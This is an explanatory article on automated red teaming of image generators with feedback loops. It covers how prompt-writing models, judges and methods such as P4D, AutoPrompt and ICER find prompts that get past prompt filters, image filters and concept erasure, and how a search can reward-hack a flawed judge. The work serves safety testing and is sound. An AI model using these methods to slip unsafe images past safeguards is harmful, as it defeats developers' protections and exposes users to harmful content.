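# Automated Red Teaming of Text-to-Image Generators with Feedback Loops

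## How a feedback loop searches for unsafe images

Automated red teaming tests text-to-image generators for unsafe output. A language model writes prompts, the generator turns them into images, and another model scores the images for harmful content. The scores guide the next prompts, so over hundreds or thousands of rounds the search moves toward prompts that produce harmful images. Developers can run these searches before a release to find and fix problems, and outside researchers run them to compare the safeguards of different systems.

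A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Researchers often use Stable Diffusion for this kind of work because anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. OpenAI offers DALL-E and ChatGPT Images to the public through its own services, which produce 4 billion images a week according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At that volume, a fault that affects one image in a million produces 4,000 bad images a week.

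### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion belongs to a family of systems, diffusion models, that make a picture by removing noise. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, set out the procedure. The starting point is pure random noise, something like the static on an untuned television. At each step the model estimates how much of the current picture is noise, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate. After many steps a clean picture remains. The prompt enters through the estimate, because at every step the model makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program combines them:

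estimate used = E(z) + s × (E(z, prompt) − E(z))

Here z is the half-finished picture, E(z) is the noise estimate without the prompt, and E(z, prompt) is the estimate with it. The operator chooses the guidance scale s, usually between 0 and 20. At s = 1 the formula reduces to the estimate with the prompt. Larger values push the picture further toward the prompt.

Since the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture on each draw. A number called the random seed fixes the noise, so the same prompt, settings and random seed give the same picture again. (A seed prompt is something else, a prompt that starts a search.) *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), an experiment that compared laypeople with professional artists, gave every participant the same four random seeds, so two people who typed identical words got identical sets of four images. The reference pictures came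 from other random seeds, so even a participant who typed the exact original prompt could not reproduce them.

For safety testing, this means that a prompt has a rate of unsafe output, and a single picture is only one sample. If a prompt produces an unsafe image one time in ten, a tester who generates one image has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and a tester who generates ten still has about a 35% chance. Schramowski and colleagues built their test set, I2P, with this in mind. It contains 4,703 prompts from real users, along with scores for how inappropriate the resulting images are.

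### Where a deployed system can stop an image

A company that offers an image generator to the public can guard against unsafe images at three points. During training, developers choose which pictures the model learns from. Once the model is in use, a classifier called a prompt filter can block a request before any image is generated. Another classifier, the image filter, checks the finished picture and withholds it if it breaks the rules.

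The makers of Stable Diffusion trained it on more than 2.32 billion English image-text pairs from the web and did not exclude pictures that the dataset's creators had marked as potentially inappropriate. Other developers filtered their training data heavily, but filtering appears to help less than one might expect. *No Safe Dose* (2026) compared models trained on data containing 1.21% unsafe images with models trained on data containing none, and measured the unsafe share of 10,000 images generated by each. That share varied more between training runs for the models with clean data, so it cannot have been zero in every run. A classifier labeled the images, so some of those counted as unsafe may be false alarms.

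Developers can also steer image generation without retraining the model. Schramowski and colleagues added a term to the formula above that pushes the noise estimate away from a written list of unwanted concepts. They offer it in four strengths, and researchers later tested "safe" versions of Stable Diffusion that use it.

Stable Diffusion also came with an image filter, but whoever runs a downloadable model can choose whether to use its filter. Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that generated, apparently without restriction, images that the filter would have blocked. A test result therefore applies to a target system, meaning the generator together with any filters used with it, and results for the model alone can differ greatly from results for the product.

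OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* shows how the layers divide the work. OpenAI tested the whole product with a fixed set of prompts designed to elicit forbidden images. For the Sunburst version of the model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen. The results differed greatly between categories. For sexual prompts, only 10.4% of the results were safe images, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% got through. For violent prompts, 83.1% were safe, 16.3% were blocked, and 0.64% got through. Almost the same share got through in both categories, but a fault in the blocking would matter far more for sexual prompts.

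OpenAI warns that these prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic and that the automated labels may contain errors. A fixed list of prompts also doesn't change when the system resists it, while a person who wanted a forbidden picture would try something else. Feedback loops are meant to address this limit.

### What red teaming means

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red teaming as a systematic process in which dedicated people or teams search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. It adds that in AI this often means searching for inputs that induce undesirable behavior. The United States government's 2023 executive order on AI similarly defined it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities," and counted discriminatory output and unforeseen behavior among the flaws.

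Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, distinguish manual red teaming, where people write the prompts and assess the results, from automated red teaming, where AI models or templates generate the prompts and classifiers sometimes grade the output. They also describe a mix, where people write a first set of prompts and a model generates many more from it. Not all automated red teaming involves feedback. A model can write ten thousand prompts before a classifier grades any of them. In a feedback loop, the model gets grades while it is still writing prompts.

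### One turn of the loop

Suppose the only thing a generator must never draw is an umbrella. The prompt filter refuses requests that mention umbrellas, the developers have removed umbrella pictures from the training data, and the image filter withholds any picture where it detects one. A tester wants to know which umbrella pictures still get past these safeguards.

The search starts from a few seed prompts, written by people or supplied by another model. The prompt writer, a language model, receives them with an instruction to write something similar, and returns "a street market on a gray morning." The tester's program calls the target system four times with this prompt and gets four pictures. The judge, which may be a classifier or a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input), gives each picture a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an umbrella.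 The scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.85 and 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, one picture in four counts as a find, and the average score is 0.27.

In the update step, the program passes the prompt and its scores back to the prompt writer in some form, and the next prompt is "commuters crossing a bridge in steady drizzle." Its scores are 0.90, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.95, an average of 0.74. The loop has moved toward wet weather without anyone specifying that umbrellas and rain go together. Another turn would probably bring more rain, which is useful up to a point. But if the search narrows to nothing but rainy streets, which is usually called collapse, it will never find that the generator also puts umbrellas on café terraces.

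Methods differ mainly in the update step. The program can change the examples the prompt writer works from, as FLIRT does. It can also adjust the prompt writer's weights by reinforcement learning, which trains it to write more prompts like those that scored high, or have a vision-language model examine the image and write advice for the next attempt. Refusals complicate all of these methods. If the prompt filter blocks a request, there is no image to score. If the image filter withholds the image, a tester with only an ordinary user's access cannot tell how close the attempt came to succeeding.

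After two turns, the success rate depends on whether the tester counts prompts or images. Both prompts produced at least one picture with an umbrella, so the success rate over prompts is 100%. Four of the eight pictures contained an umbrella, so the success rate over images is 50%. A reported rate is hard to interpret unless the tester says which was counted.

### Why images need methods of their own

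A chatbot's request and reply are both text, so one kind of classifier can often check both. An image generator also takes a text prompt, but the harm is in the picture. *ART* (2024), which presents an automated method for finding harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe images, lists this as the first difficulty. The search has to cover both text and images, and whatever guides it needs some understanding of how the two are connected. It is hard for a single model to read the picture, understand the category of harm and write the next prompt, so *ART* divides the work between two models.

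Ambiguous prompts can also produce unsafe images. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a short, ambiguous prompt that varied only by country, and generated 100 images for each of 50 countries. A nudity classifier flagged 35% of the images on average and more than 75% of those for Japan. The bias came from the training data. Among the 100 training images closest to the wording for Japan, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. Such prompts contain little that a filter would block, and the people who type them may not want nudity.

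*ART* offers larger-scale evidence of benign-looking prompts, meaning prompts that read as innocent but yield an unsafe image. Its team collected 1,000 prompts for each of 81 keywords from a public gallery of AI images. They kept only prompts that three text classifiers had all passed as safe and whose picture at least one of three image classifiers had flagged. About 15,600 prompts remained. Because a single flag was enough, many of those pictures may be harmless, but even a fraction of 15,600 would be a lot of benign-looking prompts. The reverse also happens. In OpenAI's test, 77.0% of the prompts that its staff had written to cause trouble led to safe pictures. A search that scored only the wording of prompts would therefore miss some that yield unsafe images and select others that yield safe ones.

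Each attempt also takes time and money. The faster version of OpenAI's Images 2.6 needs at least six seconds to generate a low-quality image. At that speed, a loop of 1,000 single-image turns takes an hour and forty minutes. Researchers have tested a chatbot with half a million prompts, which would take almost 35 days on this image model if run one after another. Running many requests in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the cost. Methods for images therefore have to learn more from fewer target calls.

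### From human testers to automated search

OpenAI has brought in outside red teamers for its major releases since DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues report that the DALL-E testers found a type of wording that got past the defenses against sexually explicit images, and that OpenAI strengthened those defenses before launch. For DALL-E 3, testers exploring freely found gaps in areas including misleading images and self-harm. OpenAI then used the language model GPT-4 to turn their prompts into a larger automated test.

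The idea of having a model search for failures came from work on text. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to find offensive replies. Half a million questions written without feedback drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. When the researchers trained the question writer by reinforcement learning on the classifier's scores, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word.

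With the same chatbot and classifier, changing the search raised the success rate more than tenfold. Such a rate therefore depends on how aggressive the search is and how much repetition it allows, as well as on the system under test.

Perez and colleagues recommended using both human adversaries and their automated method. A flawed classifier raises false alarms, which people can weed out afterwards, but it also misses real failures, which nobody then reviews. They also found that 36% of the questions in a comparison set written by paid human adversaries were themselves offensive, against 2.3% of the questions their model wrote without feedback and at most 19% after reinforcement learning. They took this as a sign that people and models try different kinds of questions.

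Automated red teaming with feedback loops began to include image generators in 2023. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) tested Stable Diffusion as well as dialogue systems, with a limit of 5,000 queries for images and 20,000 for dialogue. In *FLIRT*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) then made image generators the main target, arguing that human-in-the-loop testing was too expensive to scale.

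Anyone who runs or evaluates such a search faces five questions. What should the search look for, and how much of the system may it use? How should the judge score images, and what should the denominator of the success rate be? Which search method suits the target and the number of calls allowed to it? Are the prompts it finds varied, natural enough that a real person might type them, and effective on more than one system? And what should developers do with these prompts, given that a list good enough to repair a filter would also help someone defeat it?

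## Deciding what counts as a find and how much access to use

A search moves toward whatever its judge rewards, so a vague goal can waste the whole budget. In the umbrella example, if the tester never decides whether a beach parasol counts and the judge accepts parasols, the loop will soon produce one beach scene after another, because beaches are the easiest way to score. The tester ends up with a high success rate and a list of useless prompts. Before the first target call, the tester has to decide which harm to look for, which kind of user to imagine, and how much of the system's inner workings to use.

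### Writing down the harm

In FLIRT, Mehrabi and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if it might be offensive or cause anxiety. Such a broad definition helps in early exploration because it can catch harms that nobody thought to list. But it also covers images of spiders, funerals and operating theaters, and two people will often disagree about whether an image meets it.

A written criterion for each category of harm makes judgments less subjective. One for graphic violence might read, "The image shows an open wound, or blood from an injury, on a person or animal, in a realistic style. Cartoons and surgery do not count." Another developer might include cartoons. Either choice is defensible if the developer makes it before the search, when they can't yet choose a definition to make the results look better.

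Published searches often use a classifier to decide what counts as a find. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPrompt*, trained a language model to extend prompts that a generator had handled safely until the generator produced unsafe pictures. For nudity, they counted any picture that the classifier NudeNet scored above 0.45 as a success. Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, also used NudeNet, but required either a score above 0.8 or a detector's finding of sensitive body parts. A picture that scores 0.6 could be a success in the first study and a failure in the second.

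For violence, both teams used Q16, a classifier that labels images only as inappropriate or not. Liu and colleagues also used it for illegal activity, self-harm and "shocking" images. They report success on 25% of 100 self-harm prompts, but Q16 may have flagged those images for something other than self-harm.

Some harms are visible only across a set of pictures. Schramowski and colleagues found that a prompt mentioning Japan led to flagged images far more often than the same prompt for other countries, and the bias was in the difference between the rates. To find this kind of bias, a tester has to write a criterion for a set of pictures, and the judge has to score the whole set.

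### Imagining the user

*ART* focuses on ordinary users who come across unsafe images by accident. It counts a benign-looking prompt as a find if someone might plausibly type it and it produces an unsafe image, even one that doesn't match the prompt. If someone asks for a birthday party and gets a bloody scene, the mismatch is part of the harm.

Someone who is trying to get a forbidden picture cares about different things. The wording can be anything, but the picture has to be the one they want. Chin and colleagues put this into a rule for their search method, ICER, in which a language model rewrites a failed request using earlier successes as examples:

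success = 1 if U(new image) ≥ τ and sim(old image, new image) ≥ ρ, otherwise 0

U is the classifier's unsafe score, and τ is its threshold. The function sim compares the old image, made from the original request, with the new one, made from the rewritten prompt. It turns each image into a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The lowest similarity that counts is ρ, set at 0.7. If someone wants a wedding couple under an umbrella, an image of a lone umbrella on a beach passes the safety test but fails the similarity test.

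The rule has a weakness, because both pictures come from the same safeguarded generator. The search starts only from requests that the generator handled safely, so the old image is the harmless version, with the couple standing in the rain without an umbrella. High similarity therefore shows that the new picture kept the scene, but not that its forbidden part is what the person had in mind.

Even so, the second condition changes the results a great deal. PEZ, a method that optimizes prompts without calling the target, succeeded on 72.75% of the requests when any unsafe picture counted and on 9.87% when the picture also had to resemble the original. ICER fell from 80.19% to 57.37%. (Chin and colleagues' text gives the target as ESD, but the lower figures match their main results for SLD-MAX.)

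Both teams tested P4D, an older search method, on the same four versions of Stable Diffusion with added safeguards. ESD and Receler are meant to remove a concept from the model, AdvUnlearn retrains the part that processes the prompt, and SLD-MAX is the strongest setting of the steering method by Schramowski and colleagues. Each figure below is the share of starting prompts for which P4D got at least one nude picture out of three.

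| Safeguarded model | P4D's success rate, Liu and colleagues | P4D's success rate, Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 41.5% | 33.1% |
| SLD-MAX | 62.5% | 17.4% |
| Receler | 41.5% | 18.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 9.5% | 3.2% |

Liu and colleagues threw out any prompt that contained a word from a fixed list, which should have lowered their figures. Their figures are still higher than the other team's, probably because the threshold was lower and the pictures didn't have to resemble anything. The two teams also started from different prompts, so we can't tell how much each choice contributed. The two studies could leave readers with very different ideas of how well SLD-MAX works.

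The choice of starting prompts also depends on the kind of user being studied. Both teams removed the prompts that already led to unsafe pictures without any rewriting. Chin and colleagues began with 854 prompts for nudity and kept 466. This makes sense for studying determined users, since the success rate then measures how much the rewriting adds. In a search for unsafe pictures that users get by accident, the removed prompts would be the most important finds.

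### Searching with the model's weights

Testers describe their access as white-box, gray-box or black-box. With white-box access, they have the model's weights and can calculate how any change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, they see only what a user sees.

With white-box access, a tester can directly adjust the numbers a generator uses to represent a prompt. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. A text encoder processes the embeddings, and its output steers the noise estimate at every step. These calculations still work when the embeddings don't correspond to real words.

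P4D does this by comparing two noise estimates. One comes from the safeguarded model with the trial embedding e, and the other from an unprotected model with an openly unsafe prompt p. The search tries to make this quantity small:

loss(e) = ‖E_safe(z, e) − E(z, p)‖²

The half-finished picture z is the same in both. For each number in e, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that number increased slightly. The program adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the loss, recalculates the gradient and repeats. When the loss is close to zero, the safeguarded model removes noise almost exactly as the unprotected one would, so it produces nearly the same picture.

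The result is a list of numbers, but a user can only type words, so the program has to replace each position with a real token, usually the one with the closest embedding. The loss doesn't reward grammar or sense, so these tokens tend to be an odd mixture of name fragments, punctuation and unrelated words. The best point typically lies between tokens, and the nearest one may be far enough away to weaken the prompt.

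Unreadable prompts are useful for checking whether a developer has removed a concept from a model, even though they don't resemble what people type. Developers usually "erase" a concept by adjusting the model so that the concept's name no longer produces a picture of it, but other prompts may still do so. Chin and colleagues tested this with harmless objects as well as nudity. When ESD was used to erase churches, the white-box methods P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk still produced churches from 56% and 60% of the prompts, respectively. When AdvUnlearn was used, the figures were only 2% and 6%.

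A low success rate for white-box attacks is weak evidence that the concept is gone. ICER, which uses only the generated images, produced churches from 13.89% of the prompts against AdvUnlearn, more than twice the rate of the better white-box method. A tester with the weights can do everything an outsider can, so the gap reflects the limits of the two white-box searches, which can get stuck or lose strength when their results are converted to words. An audit of an erased concept should therefore use both white-box and black-box attacks. Using both matters most for models that developers release for download, because anyone who wants to undo the erasure will have the weights too.

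### Searching with only the pictures

AutoPrompt is a black-box method that Liu and colleagues compared directly with older ones. It writes prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Llama proposes 12 possible next tokens for each training prompt, and the target generates pictures from the extended prompts. A model that compares images with text and with other images then scores how close each picture comes to unsafe examples. A second language model lowers the score if the text becomes unnatural. The program keeps the best four versions, extends each in 12 ways, and repeats until it has added 15 tokens. It then trains Llama on the most successful additions, so that Llama can later produce one for a new prompt in a single step.

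This comparison covers nudity and uses 200 test prompts for each of the four safeguarded models. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower values mean more ordinary text.

| Method | Access to the target | Average search time | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | none during the search | 27.5 hours | 11,646 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | white-box | 33 hours | 2,776 |
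| P4D | white-box | 76.5 hours | 4,599 |
| AutoPrompt | black-box | 13.5 hours of training, then 41 seconds | 167 |

Liu and colleagues describe AutoPrompt as nearly a thousand times faster, but that figure leaves out training. With training included, it was two to six times faster on these 200 prompts. The older methods start over on each prompt and take roughly 8 to 23 minutes each time, so AutoPrompt saves time overall only after about 35 to 100 prompts. A tester with 20 prompts would do better with the older methods. The training also has to be repeated for each harm. A prompt-writing model trained on nudity succeeded on 8% of the self-harm prompts, against 25% for one trained on self-harm.

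Running time on the team's own hardware also doesn't show how many calls the search makes to the target. With these settings, the search generates at least 684 pictures for each training prompt, or about 68,000 for 100 prompts. On the fast version of Images 2.6, at six seconds a picture, that would take almost five days if the calls ran one after another. Liu and colleagues tested commercial services with prompts they had developed on a downloadable model.

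AutoPrompt's advantage is less clear on success rate than on speed. P4D had a higher success rate in three of the eight comparisons, including 67.2% to 44.0% for violence against Receler, although the team writes that AutoPrompt had the highest rate. The word list also favored AutoPrompt, the only method trained to avoid the banned words. When the team switched off that training, AutoPrompt's success rate for nudity against ESD fell from 61.5% to 9.5%. The older methods might have done much better if their designers had known about the list.

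Liu and colleagues also ran a control that more papers should include, adding one fixed phrase to every prompt with no search. Against Receler, this produced nudity for 30.5% of prompts, compared with 36.5% for the full method, so the search added little. Against SLD-MAX, the phrase alone succeeded on 6.5% of prompts and the full method on 70.5%. Without such a control, readers can't tell how much of a success rate comes from the feedback loop.

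Readability is a clearer advantage. Chin and colleagues measured perplexity over short stretches of text. It averaged 820 for ICER's prompts, 3,030 for real users' prompts from I2P, about 10,600 for a version of P4D that inserts tokens into an existing prompt, and 38,050 for a version that writes the whole prompt. ICER's prompts are more predictable than real users' prompts, perhaps because people often write lists of keywords separated by commas. Low perplexity rules out gibberish, but it doesn't show that a person would write the prompt.

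### Seeing what the filter blocked

If a product's image filter withholds every picture, every attempt by an outsider scores zero, and the loop has no signal for improving its prompts. Suppose the filter blocks any picture that scores 0.5 or more for containing an umbrella. It blocks the pictures from two prompts, the first with a score of 0.52 and the second with 0.99. The next prompt should resemble the first, which nearly passed, but an outsider sees only two refusals and can't tell which prompt came closer.

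With gray-box access, the tester can also see the blocked pictures, or at least their scores. GenBreak, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompts, depends on this access because its reward uses scores for blocked images. Developers have those images, and people who run a downloadable generator and its filter on their own computers can inspect a picture before the filter removes it, but customers of a commercial service can't.

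For a developer this is usually the best setting. It is much more efficient than waiting for rare successes, and it covers the filters, which a white-box search of the generator alone leaves out. The final test should still run through the normal product, and a find should count only if the picture gets past every filter. The resulting rate reflects real failures, though it overstates how quickly an outsider would find them. A low rate from an outsider's search could mean that the product is safe or that the search had too little information.

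### Searches that the law forbids

Testers may not generate sexual images of children without legal authority, whatever their purpose or access. In the United Kingdom, it is a crime to create, possess or distribute such images, including those made with AI, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet on child sexual abuse material. A search for them would break the law as soon as it produced one, and saving the results would be a further offense.

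This leaves developers unable to check one of their most important safeguards. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Hanson, the responsible Home Office minister, explained that companies were blocked from testing for these images, or faced serious legal risk if they did, so they could not find out when their safeguards failed. The UK government responded with a power to authorize testers. In a press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), it named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as possible candidates and promised a group of experts to design rules for protecting the data, preventing leaks and looking after the researchers' wellbeing.

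Since June 29, 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) has allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorized testers a defense against prosecution, but the Act alone does not protect them. The regulations can attach conditions, charge fees and create criminal penalties for testers who break the rules. Parliament must approve them in draft, according to a memorandum published by the UK Parliament. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations yet, so a developer should check for them, and obtain an authorization, before doing any testing of this kind. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* welcomes the change but points out that it permits companies to test without requiring them to.

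Besides offenses involving images of children, the Act's list includes possessing extreme pornography and creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult. A tester running a loop that looks for sexual deepfakes of real people could therefore commit an offense by making the request, before any image exists. Testers can avoid this by keeping the names and likenesses of real people out of searches for nudity.

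The prompt-writing model may be a legal problem too. The Act creates a new offense of making or possessing a "thing" made or adapted to help create sexual images of children, and "thing" includes programs and information in electronic form. The offense was not yet in force in late August 2026. In its factsheet, the government says the offense targets offenders who optimize models for abuse and will not criminalize AI developers. But a language model trained to write prompts for such images could fit the Act's wording, which is what a court would apply.

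A lawful search for adult nudity can also produce illegal images, because the tester doesn't control how old the people in a picture look. The prompt writer's instructions should exclude children and anything that suggests youth, and a separate filter should check every prompt before it reaches the target model. Before the search starts, the tester should agree with a lawyer on what to do if such an image appears anyway.

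## Scoring the images and computing a success rate

A search with a few thousand target calls produces more images than a tester can review between rounds, so software has to apply the written criterion. The software makes mistakes, which affect later rounds of the search. Published success rates for DALL-E 3 alone range from zero to more than 85%, and much of that spread comes from which judge testers use and how they turn image scores into one percentage.

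### What each judge detects

NudeNet detects nudity and nothing else. Its developers trained it from scratch on real photographs, and it reports exposed body parts.

Q16 covers more kinds of harm. It builds on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a caption that fits it get similar lists. Q16 compares a picture's list with two reference lists, which its developers derived from photographs that people had rated as morally positive or negative, and labels the picture inappropriate if its list is closer to the negative one. The photographs covered harm, inequality and degradation, but not sexual content, so testers often run both Q16 and NudeNet and count a picture if either flags it.

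Other detectors also use CLIP. LAION, the group that compiled Stable Diffusion's training pairs, added a small classifier to CLIP that flags sexual images. Stable Diffusion's image filter compares each picture with a fixed list of sensitive concepts. Google sells a ready-made detector, SafeSearch, through its Cloud Vision service. It mainly covers adult content and violence.

Newer judges are vision-language models. LLaVA Guard is an open model tuned to check images against a safety policy. Testers can also give a general model such as GPT-4V or Gemini a written criterion and ask for a verdict or a score. This is the most flexible option because testers can change the definition of harm by editing the criterion.

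Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, compared eight judges on about 10,000 images, some from the web and some from an AI image gallery. Three of the researchers labeled every picture by hand. The comparison rests on two measures. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe pictures that the judge flags. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall and poor precision. The F1 score combines the two:

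F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect judge and falls toward 0 if either precision or recall is poor. The table gives F1 scores for three of the judges, with a dash where a judge doesn't cover the category.

| Category | NudeNet | Q16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.62 | – | 0.85 |
| Shocking | – | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Violence | – | 0.65 | 0.74 |
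| Harassment | – | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Self-harm | – | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Hate | – | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Any result for self-harm or hate that relies on one of these judges is shaky. On hateful images, GPT-4V wrongly flagged 43% of the safe ones, while Q16 missed 31% of the unsafe ones. On sexual images, NudeNet scored 0.65 for photographs but 0.60 for AI-generated images, and Stable Diffusion's filter fell from 0.83 to 0.73. Developers trained most of the older classifiers on photographs, which differ in style and layout from the AI-generated images that the classifiers score here.

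The wording of the instruction matters a great deal when a general vision-language model scores the images. GPT-4V scored 0.61 overall when Qu and colleagues asked only whether an image was safe, and 0.68 to 0.71 when they supplied definitions. It was also slow and expensive at the time, taking about 50 minutes and costing about $20 per 1,000 images.

These models sometimes refuse to assess a picture, and testers treat refusals differently. Qu and colleagues counted a refusal as unsafe, as did *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to check a method for making generators safer. This assumption is risky. GPT-4.1 refused to score 242 of 582 pictures from another study, but people had labeled only 216 of the 582 as explicit, so at least 26 of the refused pictures were not clear violations.

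### Three judges, three success rates

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* how much the choice of judge can change the reported success rate. Their method, ADVPIE, uses a vision-language model to help rewrite harmless-looking prompts. They started from 30 prompts in each of 11 categories of harm, ran 20 rounds, and generated three images per prompt. A prompt succeeded if OpenAI's text moderation passed it and the judge flagged at least one of its images. On the open generator FLUX, the success rate was 58.7% with Google's Gemma as the judge, 49.6% with LLaVA Guard, and 1.2% with SafeSearch.

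Ma and colleagues attribute the low SafeSearch figure to its narrow coverage, which leaves out most of their 11 categories. But they also ran a smaller test on sexual content alone, which SafeSearch does cover, using a version of Stable Diffusion with safety training. The success rate was 37.7% when scored by Gemma, 36.7% by LLaVA Guard and 3.5% by SafeSearch. SafeSearch must also use a much narrower definition of sexual content or miss a great deal of it, and the rates alone can't show which.

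Human review did not settle the success rate, because the reviewers often disagreed. For each method and generator, three trained annotators examined 220 prompts with their images. On FLUX, ADVPIE succeeded on 2.0% of the pairs if all three annotators had to agree, on 11.0% if two had to, and on 37.0% if one was enough. The majority figure is less than a fifth of Gemma's and gives little support to the paper's statement that these prompts "reliably elicit harmful visual content."

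The comparison between methods is more reliable than the success rates. On FLUX, ADVPIE beat the three older methods, which scored between 1.0% and 5.5% by majority vote, and it also came first with each of the three automated judges. A reader could reasonably conclude that ADVPIE finds more successful prompts than its rivals, but not that more than half of its prompts produce harmful pictures. Gemma is also a poor choice for the headline figure because the same model guided ADVPIE's search. The paper describes the success test as independent of the judge that gives feedback, but that is true only of LLaVA Guard and SafeSearch.

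### Checking a judge against people

Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) studied judges more carefully in *RISE*, while developing a search method for systems that rarely fail. They had human annotators rate about 1,300 generated images as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and counted only explicit violations as unsafe.

The team then built a judge from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google vision-language model. They wrote a strict criterion for each category, ran small searches on their own computers, and examined the false alarms. They revised the wording until they had closed the loopholes, then froze it before the real comparisons. The judge receives the criterion and a picture, and returns a number between 0 and 1 with a short reason. The criterion also describes partial successes, so that a near miss scores higher than a harmless picture and the search can improve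 gradually. A picture counts as unsafe if it scores 0.7 or above.

The next table gives precision and recall for nudity on five commercial systems. InternVL2 is an open vision-language model that earlier studies used as a judge.

| Target system | Explicit images in the sample | Calibrated Gemini | NudeNet | Q16 | InternVL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 137 of 258 | .87 / .76 | .88 / .55 | .58 / .87 | .70 / .83 |
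| DALL-E 3 | 53 of 189 | .67 / .70 | .67 / .08 | .27 / .57 | .35 / .79 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 21 of 64 | .68 / .71 | .71 / .24 | .80 / .19 | .33 / .95 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22 of 87 | .56 / .91 | .17 / .05 | .22 / .09 | .29 / .95 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26 of 164 | .51 / .73 | .60 / .12 | .16 / .81 | .19 / .88 |

On DALL-E 3, NudeNet and the Gemini judge have the same precision, but NudeNet flagged far fewer pictures. It flagged about six, of which about four were explicit, while Gemini flagged about 55, of which about 37 were explicit. Going by NudeNet, 3% of the sample was explicit, but people had found 28%. InternVL2 flagged too many pictures. It caught 42 of the 53 explicit ones but also flagged about 78 others.

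NudeNet found 55% of the violations on Leonardo.ai but only 5% to 24% on the other four systems. (The paper's text gives 4–8% for hardened systems, which doesn't match its table.) Leonardo.ai has the weakest safeguards of the five, so openly explicit pictures get through. On the stricter products, the company's own image filter has probably removed the pictures that a standard detector would recognize, leaving the ones such detectors tend to miss. A judge that does well on an open model may therefore miss nearly all the violations on a commercial product.

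Human labels have limits too. A common measure of agreement between annotators is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. For nudity it was between 0.46 and 0.57, which is moderate and close to the 0.47 that Qu and colleagues report for their own labels. For the other categories on DALL-E 3 it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. The Gemini judge's precision in these categories was only about 50%. Some of this low precision comes from the judge's errors, and some comes from pictures on which people can't agree, such as those with a red liquid that may or may not be blood.

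The results depend heavily on the threshold. On a set of 582 pictures with sexual content, raising Gemini's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased precision from 70% to 95% but cut recall from 84% to 39%. Anyone who changes the judge, even to a newer model, has to calibrate it again. With the same criterion, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 30% of the violations at a threshold of 0.7, but 70% at 0.5. The good results aren't specific to one company's model, though. Six other vision-language models, including two open Qwen models, reached the same decision as Gemini 2.5 Flash on 75–84% of the pictures and matched the human labels about as well.

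The study favors Gemini in several ways. The team chose Gemini's threshold with access to the human labels but left the older judges at the thresholds from earlier papers, so NudeNet might have found more violations at a lower threshold. For the main nudity sample, the team also took extra images from Gemini's highest score band. The sample therefore probably underrepresents violations that Gemini scored low and overstates its recall. The annotators came from the authors' own team and had almost no written guidance, so outsiders might have labeled some images differently. The authors work at White Circle, which sells tools for testing AI systems and filtering their output, so it has a commercial interest in showing that existing safety tests are weak.

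None of this is likely to explain a gap between 8% and 70% recall, but it does mean a tester should treat the Gemini figures as one team's estimate and label a few hundred images from the actual target before relying on any judge.

### How a search learns its judge's mistakes

A judge's errors can misdirect a search, just as a vague criterion can. If the judge in the umbrella search mistakes large mushrooms for umbrellas, the search may soon produce little but mushrooms, because the generator's safeguards don't block them. Researchers call this reward hacking. The prompt writer gets better at earning high scores without getting better at the task the scores were supposed to measure.

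False positives are a bigger risk in a search than in an ordinary evaluation. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pictures barely affects the results of a test on a fixed set of prompts. But a search can find the unusual pictures that the judge gets wrong and produce them repeatedly, especially when real violations are hard to get.

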